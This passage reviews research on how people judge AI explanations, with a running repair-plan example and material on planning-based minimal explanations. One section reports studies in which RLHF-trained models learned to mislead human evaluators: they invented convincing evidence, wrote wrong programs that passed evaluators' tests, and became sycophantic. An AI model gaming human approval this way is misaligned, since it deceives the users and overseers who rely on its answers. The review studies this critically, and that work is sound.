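Averaged over the versions with and without sources, adding an explanation raised the acceptance of correct answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. These figures are very close to those for the invented explanation A. This result is clearer than the one for wrong answers in the exam experiment because each cell has three times as many judgements. The two results don't contradict each other, because a 7-point rise among the exam answers would have been well within the margin of error.

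People rated how well each response justified its answer. When the response had an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question if it had no explanation, and 28 percent did if it had one. This could matter a great deal when a plan leaves something out. Ana might discover the rule about receipts by asking what else the manufacturer requires, but a satisfying explanation could stop her from asking. Follow-up questions don't always help, though. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues let 16 people question ChatGPT freely, and in 9 of the 13 tasks where its first answer was wrong, participants still ended up agreeing with that answer.

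Sources helped users catch errors more than explanations did. Sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of correct answers by 6. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 percent, which undid most of the improvement.

The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages that would usually have corrected Theta's wrong answers. But people opened a link only about a quarter of the times they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who ignored the links and 19.5 percent when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open links.

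For Ana, the equivalent would be a link to the manufacturer's warranty terms. It would make it easier for her to discover that the plan omits the receipt, though the link alone wouldn't show her the omission.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002).

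The contradictions were accidental and confined to three questions, so the questions could explain part of the difference. Still, in a separate fact-checking experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) also found that contradictions helped people recognize wrong explanations. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41 percent) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation stated that it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

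The main switch step and the lock step in Ana's plan contradict each other in the same way, but the contradiction is harder to see because neither step mentions the Wi-Fi. In Kim's experiment, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even when all the figures they needed were in one paragraph.

### What arguing both sides changes

Si and colleagues tested arguments for and against a claim well before the exam experiment, using a much older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Eighty people each checked twenty claims that other people had written to fool readers. Sixteen saw only the claims. Four other groups of sixteen each saw a different aid: ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation in which the model used those passages to argue that the claim was true or false, both the passages and the explanation, or one argument for each side. The model's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

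Claims divide into those on which the one-sided explanation was right and those on which it was wrong. People judged them correctly this often:

| | Explanation was right | Explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| For and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People spent about a minute per claim with the one-sided explanation and about two and a half minutes with the passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74 percent with the explanation and 73 percent with the passages, but people who read the explanation made a far larger share of their mistakes where the model was wrong. They commonly said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

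When the model was wrong, people judged 56 percent of claims correctly with arguments for and against, compared with 35 percent with a one-sided explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy was 14 points lower with the arguments for and against. Judging 35 percent of claims correctly when the model is wrong means agreeing with 65 percent of its wrong verdicts. Converting accuracy to agreement rates in this way gives a d′, which measures how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, of 0.74 for the one-sided explanation and 0.76 for the arguments for and against. The bias measure c moves from −0.76 to −0.23, which indicates a weaker tendency to agree with the model.

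Reading arguments for both sides thus made people much less inclined to side with the model, but no better at telling when it was wrong. This is partly because people who read both arguments never saw the model's verdict. But the pattern was similar in the exam experiment, where participants did see the answer. Compared with showing only the argument for the answer, showing the arguments for and against it roughly halved the bias (from −0.42 to −0.19) and changed d′ by only 0.10, well within the margin of error. Neither experiment supports the conclusion of Palod and colleagues that two-sided explanations are the only kind that "genuinely improves" discrimination.

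Participants' reasons suggest why discrimination improved so little. Si and colleagues found that in 42 percent of cases people chose the side they found more convincing, so they can be misled when the model writes a better argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for the claim just repeated it, and the argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball has no way to choose between two equally confident statements. In another 27 percent of cases the two sides in effect agreed, sometimes because the model could not make a case for the false side, and people adopted the shared conclusion.

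An argument against a plan is therefore most useful if it points to something the user can check. "The manufacturer may require a receipt before the visit" would prompt Ana to check the warranty terms. "The technician may be delayed" applies to good and bad plans alike, like the list of possible mistakes with the integral. A model could also invent a requirement, as it invented the diagnosis service, and Ana would then reject a plan because of it.

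### How often the model is wrong

In the exam experiment, half the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues chose this because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect model, so every explanation would look good. The false trust figures therefore describe a far less reliable assistant than most people would keep using. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, H the acceptance rate for correct answers and F the rate for wrong ones, then:

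false trust = eF / [eF + (1 − e)H]

With the acceptance rates from the exam experiment, this gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answer only | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

False trust falls even though people are no better at catching errors, as with the invented explanation A. The calculation assumes they would accept the same shares when errors are rare. They might well become less watchful, in which case false trust would be higher than the table shows.

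Which explanation produces more correct verdicts also depends on the error rate. In the exam experiment, showing arguments for and against an answer works better than showing only the argument for it only if more than about 36 percent of the answers are wrong. The fact-checking results of Si and colleagues give a similar threshold of 40 percent. Both are rough estimates from small experiments, but a test in which half the answers are wrong is above both thresholds and so favours showing both arguments.

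If a model is wrong one time in twenty, showing people arguments for and against its answer, instead of only the argument for it, would lead them to accept about 6 fewer wrong answers per thousand and reject about 60 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. This could easily be the case for Ana, since rejecting a sound plan means spending a few more minutes with the assistant, whereas accepting this one means a technician outside a locked door and a washing machine that still doesn't work.

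## Confident wording and missing steps

When people call language-model text fluent, they can mean that its grammar is polished, that it sounds certain, or that it seems complete, with no visible gap between steps. The explanation under Ana's plan has all three properties, but text can have one without the others. For example, a polished sentence can express doubt. If "fluent" text makes people accept more bad plans, the remedy depends on which property is responsible.

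### Errors planted in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) separately varied the certainty and completeness of a model's reasoning in an experiment with 800 American crowdworkers. Each person saw one social situation, shown as a picture and short description, along with the model's step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the situations, and half contradicted it. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

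The researchers started with error-free reasoning written by GPT-4V. They instructed the model to describe only what the picture and text showed, include every critical step and avoid contradictions. Two human reviewers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, checked the results, and GPT-4V rewrote any that failed.

To plant an error, the researchers chose a sentence that mattered to the verdict. They made an omission by deleting the sentence and editing the surrounding text so it still read smoothly, and a contradiction by rewriting the sentence to negate its original claim. They made an invention by adding a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported. In a sample of 120 flawed versions, reviewers found the intended error in 95.8 percent and an unintended extra error in 3.3 percent.

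They changed the tone by swapping words. Hedged versions used words like "might", "perhaps" and "seems", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". The versions were almost equally long, so length can't explain any effect of tone.

The d′ values below follow from the published rates and compare each kind of flawed text with clean text:

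| | Reported an error | d′ | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Readers were about half as good at telling text with omissions from clean text as they were at telling text with other errors from clean text. The question may explain some of this gap. A missing step isn't exactly a factual or logical error, so a reader could notice one and still answer no. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing premise was too obvious to state.

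The verdict also had a large effect on how many errors people reported. When it matched the benchmark, 4 percent reported an error in clean reasoning and 31 percent reported one in reasoning with an omission. When it contradicted the benchmark, the figures were 27 and 48 percent. Some of the 27 percent may have been right, since reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict presumably contains an error. Detection of contradictions and inventions was also 27 points higher when the verdict contradicted the benchmark. Ana wants a free repair on Thursday and the plan promises one, so she is probably more like the people who read a verdict they agreed with, who raised few false alarms but missed more real errors.

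People who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed the error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for error-free text. This doesn't establish that noticing an error lowered trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have been readier to report errors. But the ratings are consistent with people discounting reasoning once they see a flaw in it, which would be fairly reassuring and would mean the difficulty is getting them to see the flaw.

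### What the confident tone changed

Participants reported an error in 50.4 percent of hedged items, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

In Park and colleagues' regression, confident wording has a coefficient of −0.49 for error detection, which means it multiplies the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61. If 69 percent of readers catch a contradiction, confident wording would lower that to about 58 percent. If 39 percent catch an omission, it would lower that to about 29 percent.

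Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but the evidence is weaker than the coefficient suggests. The raw difference between confident and neutral wording is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the difference between confident and hedged wording is about 2.2.

The percentages for each tone also appear to combine flawed and clean text. Their average is 46 percent, close to the average for all four kinds of text (48) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58). Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms. If confident wording multiplied the odds by 0.61 for every kind of text, false alarms would fall from 15.5 to about 10 percent, while d′ for contradictions would fall only from 1.51 to 1.47. People would be reporting fewer errors, real or not, which is the same kind of shift in bias that the invented explanation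 A produced. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, so readers may also have become somewhat worse at telling flawed text from clean text.

A shift in bias would still matter to Ana. If confident wording makes her less likely to object, she will approve more flawed plans, even if she can tell them from sound ones as well as before.

### The same errors in Ana's plan

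Ana's plan contains one error of each type. The online diagnosis service is invented, the steps involving the main switch and the phone-operated lock contradict each other, and the receipt is left out. Based on the experiment, she is most likely to overlook the missing receipt.

The published detection rates are probably too high for all three of Ana's errors, because participants had more information than she does. They could compare an invented detail with the picture next to it, find both halves of a contradiction in the text, and often work out a deleted premise from the situation in front of them. But Ana has more reason to be careful than a crowdworker judging a stranger's behaviour.

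The mapping between moral reasoning and plans also has a more basic weakness. Anyone can check afterwards whether a plan achieved its goal, but a moral verdict can only be compared with the label the benchmark's annotators agreed on. If the plan omits the receipt, it fails because no technician comes, whereas deleting a premise from moral reasoning leaves the verdict as good or bad as before.

### Omissions in real model output

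Park and colleagues also asked six models to reason about 200 of the situations and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions were the most common error, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the outputs.

That figure is hard to reconcile with a smaller follow-up, in which the classifier found any error in only 23 percent of GPT-5.2's outputs. The classifier reported errors in 20 percent of clean texts in another check, so 23 percent is hardly more than it would find if there were no errors. A human review of some of the classifications showed 92 percent agreement, which gives the ranking of error types some support, but the rates are much less certain.

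Models also had trouble finding omissions. Park and colleagues asked the six models to look for planted errors. The models caught 30 to 68 percent of the omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions and 50 to 88 percent of the inventions.

The model judge's ability to catch omissions depended heavily on the wording of the request. Given the same question as the human participants, it caught 31 percent of omissions and raised false alarms on 20 percent of clean texts (d′ = 0.35). With definitions of the three error types, it caught 79 percent at the same false alarm rate, and d′ rose to 1.65. Adding an instruction to check for a missing premise raised the catch rate to 90 percent, but the model then reported errors in half the clean texts, and d′ fell to 1.28. The definitions helped the model tell flawed texts from clean ones, while the added instruction mostly made it readier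 to report an error. Park and colleagues didn't give the definitions to their human participants. If people respond to them as the model did, the participants' 39 percent for omissions is partly due to the vague question.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

If confident wording makes people less ready to object, one remedy is for models to express doubt. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one and places it. The person normally can't see GPT-4.1's board. In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges in which only 36 percent of the moves were correct. They said how they would respond to each move, such as by accepting or undoing it.

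Each participant saw one of five versions. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages:

| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Message and a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
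| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The original messages were often vague, and people who read them couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding about five words to describe the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of correct ones almost unchanged. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this, because people knew which piece they wanted and could compare it with the description. Naming what each step of Ana's plan needs, such as the home Wi-Fi, would take about as many words.

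Hedges helped further when the researchers added them only to wrong moves, hedging about half of those. But this required identifying the wrong moves, and an assistant able to do that could choose a different piece instead.

The researchers also tried placing the hedges where GPT-4.1's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. People then did worse than with the description alone: their acceptance rate fell 18 points for correct moves but only 7 points for wrong ones. For the moves in this experiment, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating correct from wrong, so the hedges mostly gave people reasons to doubt moves at random.

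The hedges that models add unprompted are only slightly more informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without an essential detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers came with no warning.

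When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong guesses and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to complete questions, but the difference was not significant. If planners behave the same way, Ana can't tell from the wording which steps the model guessed. Asking for a confidence figure may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of how good their explanations were.

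Only 2.1 percent of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected used emphatic words like "definitely", and most were plain statements. Park and colleagues found emphatic words in 35 to 50 percent of outputs, but two of their three prompts explicitly asked the model to express its certainty. Their confident condition may therefore be more emphatic than most text that users see. But plain statements can have much the same effect. In the experiments reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people took unhedged answers as a sign that the model was certain.

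The same experiments suggest that hedging can help. When wrong answers were reliably hedged and right answers were reliably confident, people learned the pattern within about 20 rounds. They then relied on 99 percent of the confident answers and about 1 percent of the hedged ones. Someone who uses a planner every day could learn this pattern if the planner's hedges were informative. Ana may not get enough practice to learn it, since she may arrange only one washing machine repair in several years.

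More detailed displays of uncertainty also have problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more but did not help them detect errors better. Marking uncertainty for the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

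"Fluent" can refer to several properties, but these experiments isolate only expressed certainty. Park and colleagues varied how complete the reasoning was, but they hid the gaps so that it still looked complete. To test the effect of apparent completeness, researchers would need to compare how people respond to the same gap when it is disguised and when it is visible. Neither Park and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested grammatical polish by comparing polished text with a clumsy version of the same content.

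### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models, may make their text more convincing than it deserves to be. In RLHF, people compare or rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the chat model can improve its score by making wrong answers look right.

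Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

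After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted many more of their mistakes. For answers about stories, the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with a task-specific reward model, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

On the programming task, people approved more programs and also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, even though they spent slightly longer on each. Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken judgements by 14.4. If the programs were correct about as often as before, nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs.

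Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Training thus removed some of the contradictions that helped people reject wrong explanations in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and Si and colleagues. The programs became harder to read, but wrong ones still fooled evaluators by passing the few tests they wrote.

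Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may account for much of this. The software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was true.

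Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer language model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the training on programs, so the disputed rise in false acceptance has not been retested.

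In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting text short is common in training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources.

Both sides accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews related evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The two sides disagree about how much ordinary training on raters' judgements makes models misleading.

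For plans, a reward model without access to the relevant facts may be quite realistic. A rater comparing two plans for Ana's repair probably doesn't know the manufacturer's rule about receipts, and may well prefer the plan without the extra step because it is shorter. The rater would know more after Thursday.

*RLHS* (2025) describes a training method based on this idea, in which feedback comes after a simulation of what happens next. In tests of fabrication, flattery and privacy, a model trained this way did better than one trained on immediate feedback. But when people tried both kinds of model in a simulated marketplace, they were initially slightly more satisfied with the one trained on immediate feedback.

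## Minimal explanations from automated planning

Every explanation leaves something out, as Ana's assistant left out the receipt. A language model has no explicit rule for deciding whether such an omission is harmless, but research on automated planning offers one. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed that a planner should correct only the user's beliefs that make a good plan look bad, which they call model reconciliation. One version of this method guarantees, by definition, that the omitted facts cannot make the plan look bad later.

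### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A planning program's model of the task is the formal description it works from, including what each action costs. The user also has a model of the task, though only in her head, and it may differ from the program's. Model reconciliation then goes as follows:

1. The planner finds the cheapest plan in its own model.
2. It checks the plan against its estimate of the user's model. If the plan is the cheapest there too, the user needs no explanation.
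3. Otherwise the plan looks wasteful or unworkable to the user, and the planner lists the points on which the two models differ.
4. It searches for a set of corrections to the user's model after which the plan is the cheapest there as well. These corrections are the explanation.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. With P for the planner's model and U for the user's, the starting point is:

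C(π, P) = C\*(P), but C(π, U) > C\*(U)

A set of corrections E is a complete explanation if:

C(π, U + E) = C\*(U + E)

Here U + E is the user's model after the corrections. Each correction must bring the user's model closer to P. The minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the user later learns about.

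An explanation is "complete" in the technical sense when the user can no longer see a better plan. It may still leave out most of what she doesn't know.

### Four differences and one correction

Suppose that a planning program with an accurate model arranges Ana's repair. Its plan is to upload the receipt, book the visit for Thursday, unlock the door from the phone, and lock it again afterwards. Each step costs one unit. Ana would have expected only the last three steps, because she doesn't know four things:

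- **Receipt rule:** a warranty visit requires an uploaded receipt.
- **Registration rule:** a warranty visit requires a registered machine.
- **Automatic registration:** uploading the receipt also registers the machine.
- **Saturday visits:** technicians also come on Saturdays.

She does know that customers can register a machine as a separate step, but she thinks it is optional. How the plan looks to her depends on which of the four facts she learns:

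| What Ana learns | How the four-step plan looks to her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Works, but wastes a step on the receipt |
| Receipt rule | Best plan |
| Registration rule | Fails, because no step registers the machine |
| Automatic registration | Works, but wastes a step |
| Saturday visits | Works, but wastes a step |
| Receipt rule and registration rule | Fails, because no step registers the machine |
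| Receipt rule and automatic registration | Best plan |
| Registration rule and automatic registration | Best plan (tied with registering separately) |
| All four | Best plan |

The receipt rule alone is the minimally complete explanation. But if Ana later reads about the registration rule, the plan will look broken to her even though it works. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by including automatic registration along with either of the two rules. Nothing else on the list would then change her judgment of the plan. Neither explanation has to include the Saturday visits.

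The example copies the structure of one by Chakraborti and colleagues, in which a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, and tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. They prove that there can be several minimally monotonic explanations, and that one of them need not contain the minimally complete explanation. The choice between equally short explanations may also matter to users. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that people value corrections differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

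Minimal explanations are not always short, and they can take a long time to compute. If the user's model differs from the planner's in n ways, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method by deleting random parts of a model to simulate the user's ignorance. When the models had ten differences, one to three corrections were enough in tasks about stacking blocks and driving a rover. In delivery tasks with five differences, the explanation needed four or five corrections. The search took nearly two hours for one block-stacking problem with ten differences.

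### When the planner is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation starts from a plan that is already the best in the planner's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the method, begins the process with the question "Why plan π?" A user who wants to catch errors is instead asking whether the plan is any good.

The method can still help her, depending on what she knows. Suppose the planner's model lacks the receipt rule, so its plan is just to book the visit and work the lock. If Ana knows the rule, the plan fails in her model, and the planner tries to correct her by explaining that a warranty visit doesn't require a receipt. This is false, but it brings up the exact rule the planner is missing, so she can object. If Ana doesn't know the rule either, the two models agree and the plan already looks best to her, so the minimal explanation is empty and doesn't mention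 the receipt.

A minimal explanation is therefore a good way to reveal a disagreement between the user and the planner, but it doesn't help when both lack the same information, as in Ana's original problem with the receipt.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, apply the first kind to a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the arm can't open a drawer, a language model compares the question with the robot's records of known objects, visible objects and possible actions. It might answer that the records list the drawer as already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its record. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user, because the question shows what the user expected.

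The user still has to notice a problem and ask about it. When she disputes a fact, such as whether a drawer is open, the robot accepts her version, so a mistaken user can introduce an error into a correct record.

### Two studies with a search-and-rescue robot

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, tested these explanations on people. In their scenario, a robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander outside has only the old map. Rubble has closed some paths and collapsed walls have opened others, so every difference between the two models is a difference between two maps. They compared three kinds of explanation:

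- a model patch, which gives every difference between the maps
- a plan patch, which gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan, and so shows that the plan can be carried out but not always that it is the best
- a minimally complete explanation

They left out minimally monotonic explanations, which they consider useful mainly when a robot explains many plans over time.

In the first study, participants played the robot. Each explained 12 plans to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve people were asked to convey that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Another ten were asked to do the same using as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that people would prefer minimal explanations when communication is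 limited, which is plausible, although these ten people had been told to be brief. Both groups were more convinced that map changes were necessary to explain a plan than that they were sufficient, and many in the first group added notes in their own words.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. Before answering, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They could also skip the problem. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Participants received ten dollars and a bonus of up to ten more, depending on their score.

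On six maps, everyone saw the robot's best plan with one of the three kinds of explanation, chosen at random. On the other maps, some people saw either a plan that was optimal on the outdated map or a compromise between that plan and the robot's best one. Those who asked for an explanation gave the right answer in the great majority of cases. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

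Every plan participants saw reached the goal, though some routes were longer than necessary. The researchers told participants that accepting an unworkable plan would lose them 400 points, but only to discourage guessing, and they acknowledge that the set contained no such plan. The study therefore has no false acceptance rate, and the growth in trust could not have been misplaced in the way that matters to Ana. It also can't show how much the explanations helped, because participants chose when to ask for them and there was no comparison group without them.

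In one result, people came close to detecting an omission. On a few maps, the plan patch left out a difference that people needed to see that the route was optimal. For those maps, the researchers counted "merely workable" as the right answer, even though the route was in fact the best one, and most people gave that answer. So people could tell what an explanation had and hadn't established, at least on a small map with the route drawn on it. Ana would find this harder with the manufacturer's rules, which aren't on any map she can look at.

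The study also shows how much it can cost to choose plans for how they look. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that were optimal on the outdated map needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16. Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. (The published counts don't quite fit the design: they add up to 447 cases, whereas 27 people with 12 maps each make 324.)

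Later authors have described this evidence generously. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites it when calling model reconciliation a "natural and effective approach" to explaining plans. That description is fair if "effective" means that people understood why a good plan was good. The second study aimed to find out whether explanations could convince people that plans were correct and optimal, but a test of whether people catch errors would need flawed plans.

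### The same sentence without the computation

The guarantee behind a minimal explanation depends on several conditions:

- The planner's model is accurate, and the plan is the best one in it.
- The planner has a good estimate of what the user believes.
- The planner has computed the set of corrections and checked that the plan is best after them.
- The user can work out for herself that the plan is best once she has the corrections.

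The last condition is demanding. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user can plan as well as the planner. Some participants asked for explanations of routes that were already optimal on their own maps, which suggests that not all users can, although the points system also encouraged caution.

Estimating the user's beliefs is also hard. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes one way around this problem, which is to compute a single explanation that works for several possible users. It will often be longer, since it has to correct each user's mistakes.

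A language model that writes a short explanation on request normally meets none of these conditions, and the reader may have no way to tell. If uploading a receipt in the four-step plan did *not* register the machine, a planning program with an accurate model would add a fifth step. A language model might write the same four steps and explain that the manufacturer requires a receipt before a warranty visit. That explanation is true, and it is word for word the minimally complete explanation of the plan that worked. Ana would add the receipt rule to what she knows, see no better plan, and approve, but no technician would come because the machine wouldn't be registered.

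Both explanations omit the registration rule. The planner had checked that the plan satisfied the rule in the first case, but nobody had checked in the second, where the omission is the error. Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how often readers might miss such an error. People both missed the error and reported high reliance in 27.5 percent of the cases with an omission, about twice the share for contradictions or inventions.

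The language model's sentence was true, but nothing requires a language model's explanation to be true. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's model, and they point out that a planner without this requirement could deceive the user with explanations that contradict its own model.

A planner can still compute the explanation, with a language model used only for the wording. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) does this for conflicts between goals. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The planner computes the minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that cannot all be met, though the rest can be if any one is dropped. Here the only such set is dinner and the match. If the current plan includes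 the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the language model turns the question into a formal query, the planner works out that the match must be dropped, and the language model puts that answer into a sentence.

In this design, the language model can still make wording errors, but it doesn't choose which facts matter. The planner's description of the task can also be incomplete. In a pilot study, users without special training often struggled to think of questions, and the researchers added a component that suggests some. Their main study compares how well the conversational system and one that uses fixed templates help people complete a planning task. It doesn't test whether people catch flawed plans.

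### What people leave out

A language model that imitated people might do reasonably well without any computation if people were good at judging which facts an explanation can leave out. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether they are. The researchers gave 20 people four planning tasks, each with its best plan, and asked them to explain why an added restriction made the plan worse or the task impossible. One question was why a delivery takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck.

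The researchers tested each reason by removing the corresponding detail from the task. If the meat no longer spoils, for instance, both trucks can take the same route, and the difference disappears. They measured this as the degree of convergence:

convergence = 1 − (cost difference without the detail / original cost difference)

A value of 1 means that the detail accounts for the whole difference in cost between the two plans, and 0 means that it is irrelevant. An explanation may leave out any detail with a value of 0, since removing that detail doesn't bring the plans any closer in cost.

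The participants' 160 explanations contained 265 such reasons. Of these, 60 percent accounted for the whole difference, 22 percent for part of it and 18 percent for none of it. In a task about a satellite, people often blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. In a building task, many mentioned the extra time needed to gather materials for bigger houses but not the time to load and unload the materials.

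Krarup and colleagues emphasise the 60 percent and recommend that automatic explanations resemble the human ones in this respect. The other 40 percent matter at least as much to a user who relies on the explanation. The figures may overstate the problem somewhat, since several partial reasons in one explanation might add up to a full one. Still, explaining a plan that nobody has checked is harder than what these people did, because they had the whole task in front of them, knew which plan was better, and only had to explain why.

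### Whether shorter text helps

No published experiment appears to have tested whether minimal explanations help people find errors in plans written by language models. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on explanation length, which is a different property. A minimal explanation contains what the user needs in order to see that a plan is good, and a short explanation may leave some of that out.

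People may not read a long explanation at all, which is an argument for brevity. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers hid an attention test in the explanations, and 87 percent of the participants who were given it failed, though the researchers admit they had hidden it too well. But a longer explanation also gives a wrong answer more room to contradict itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

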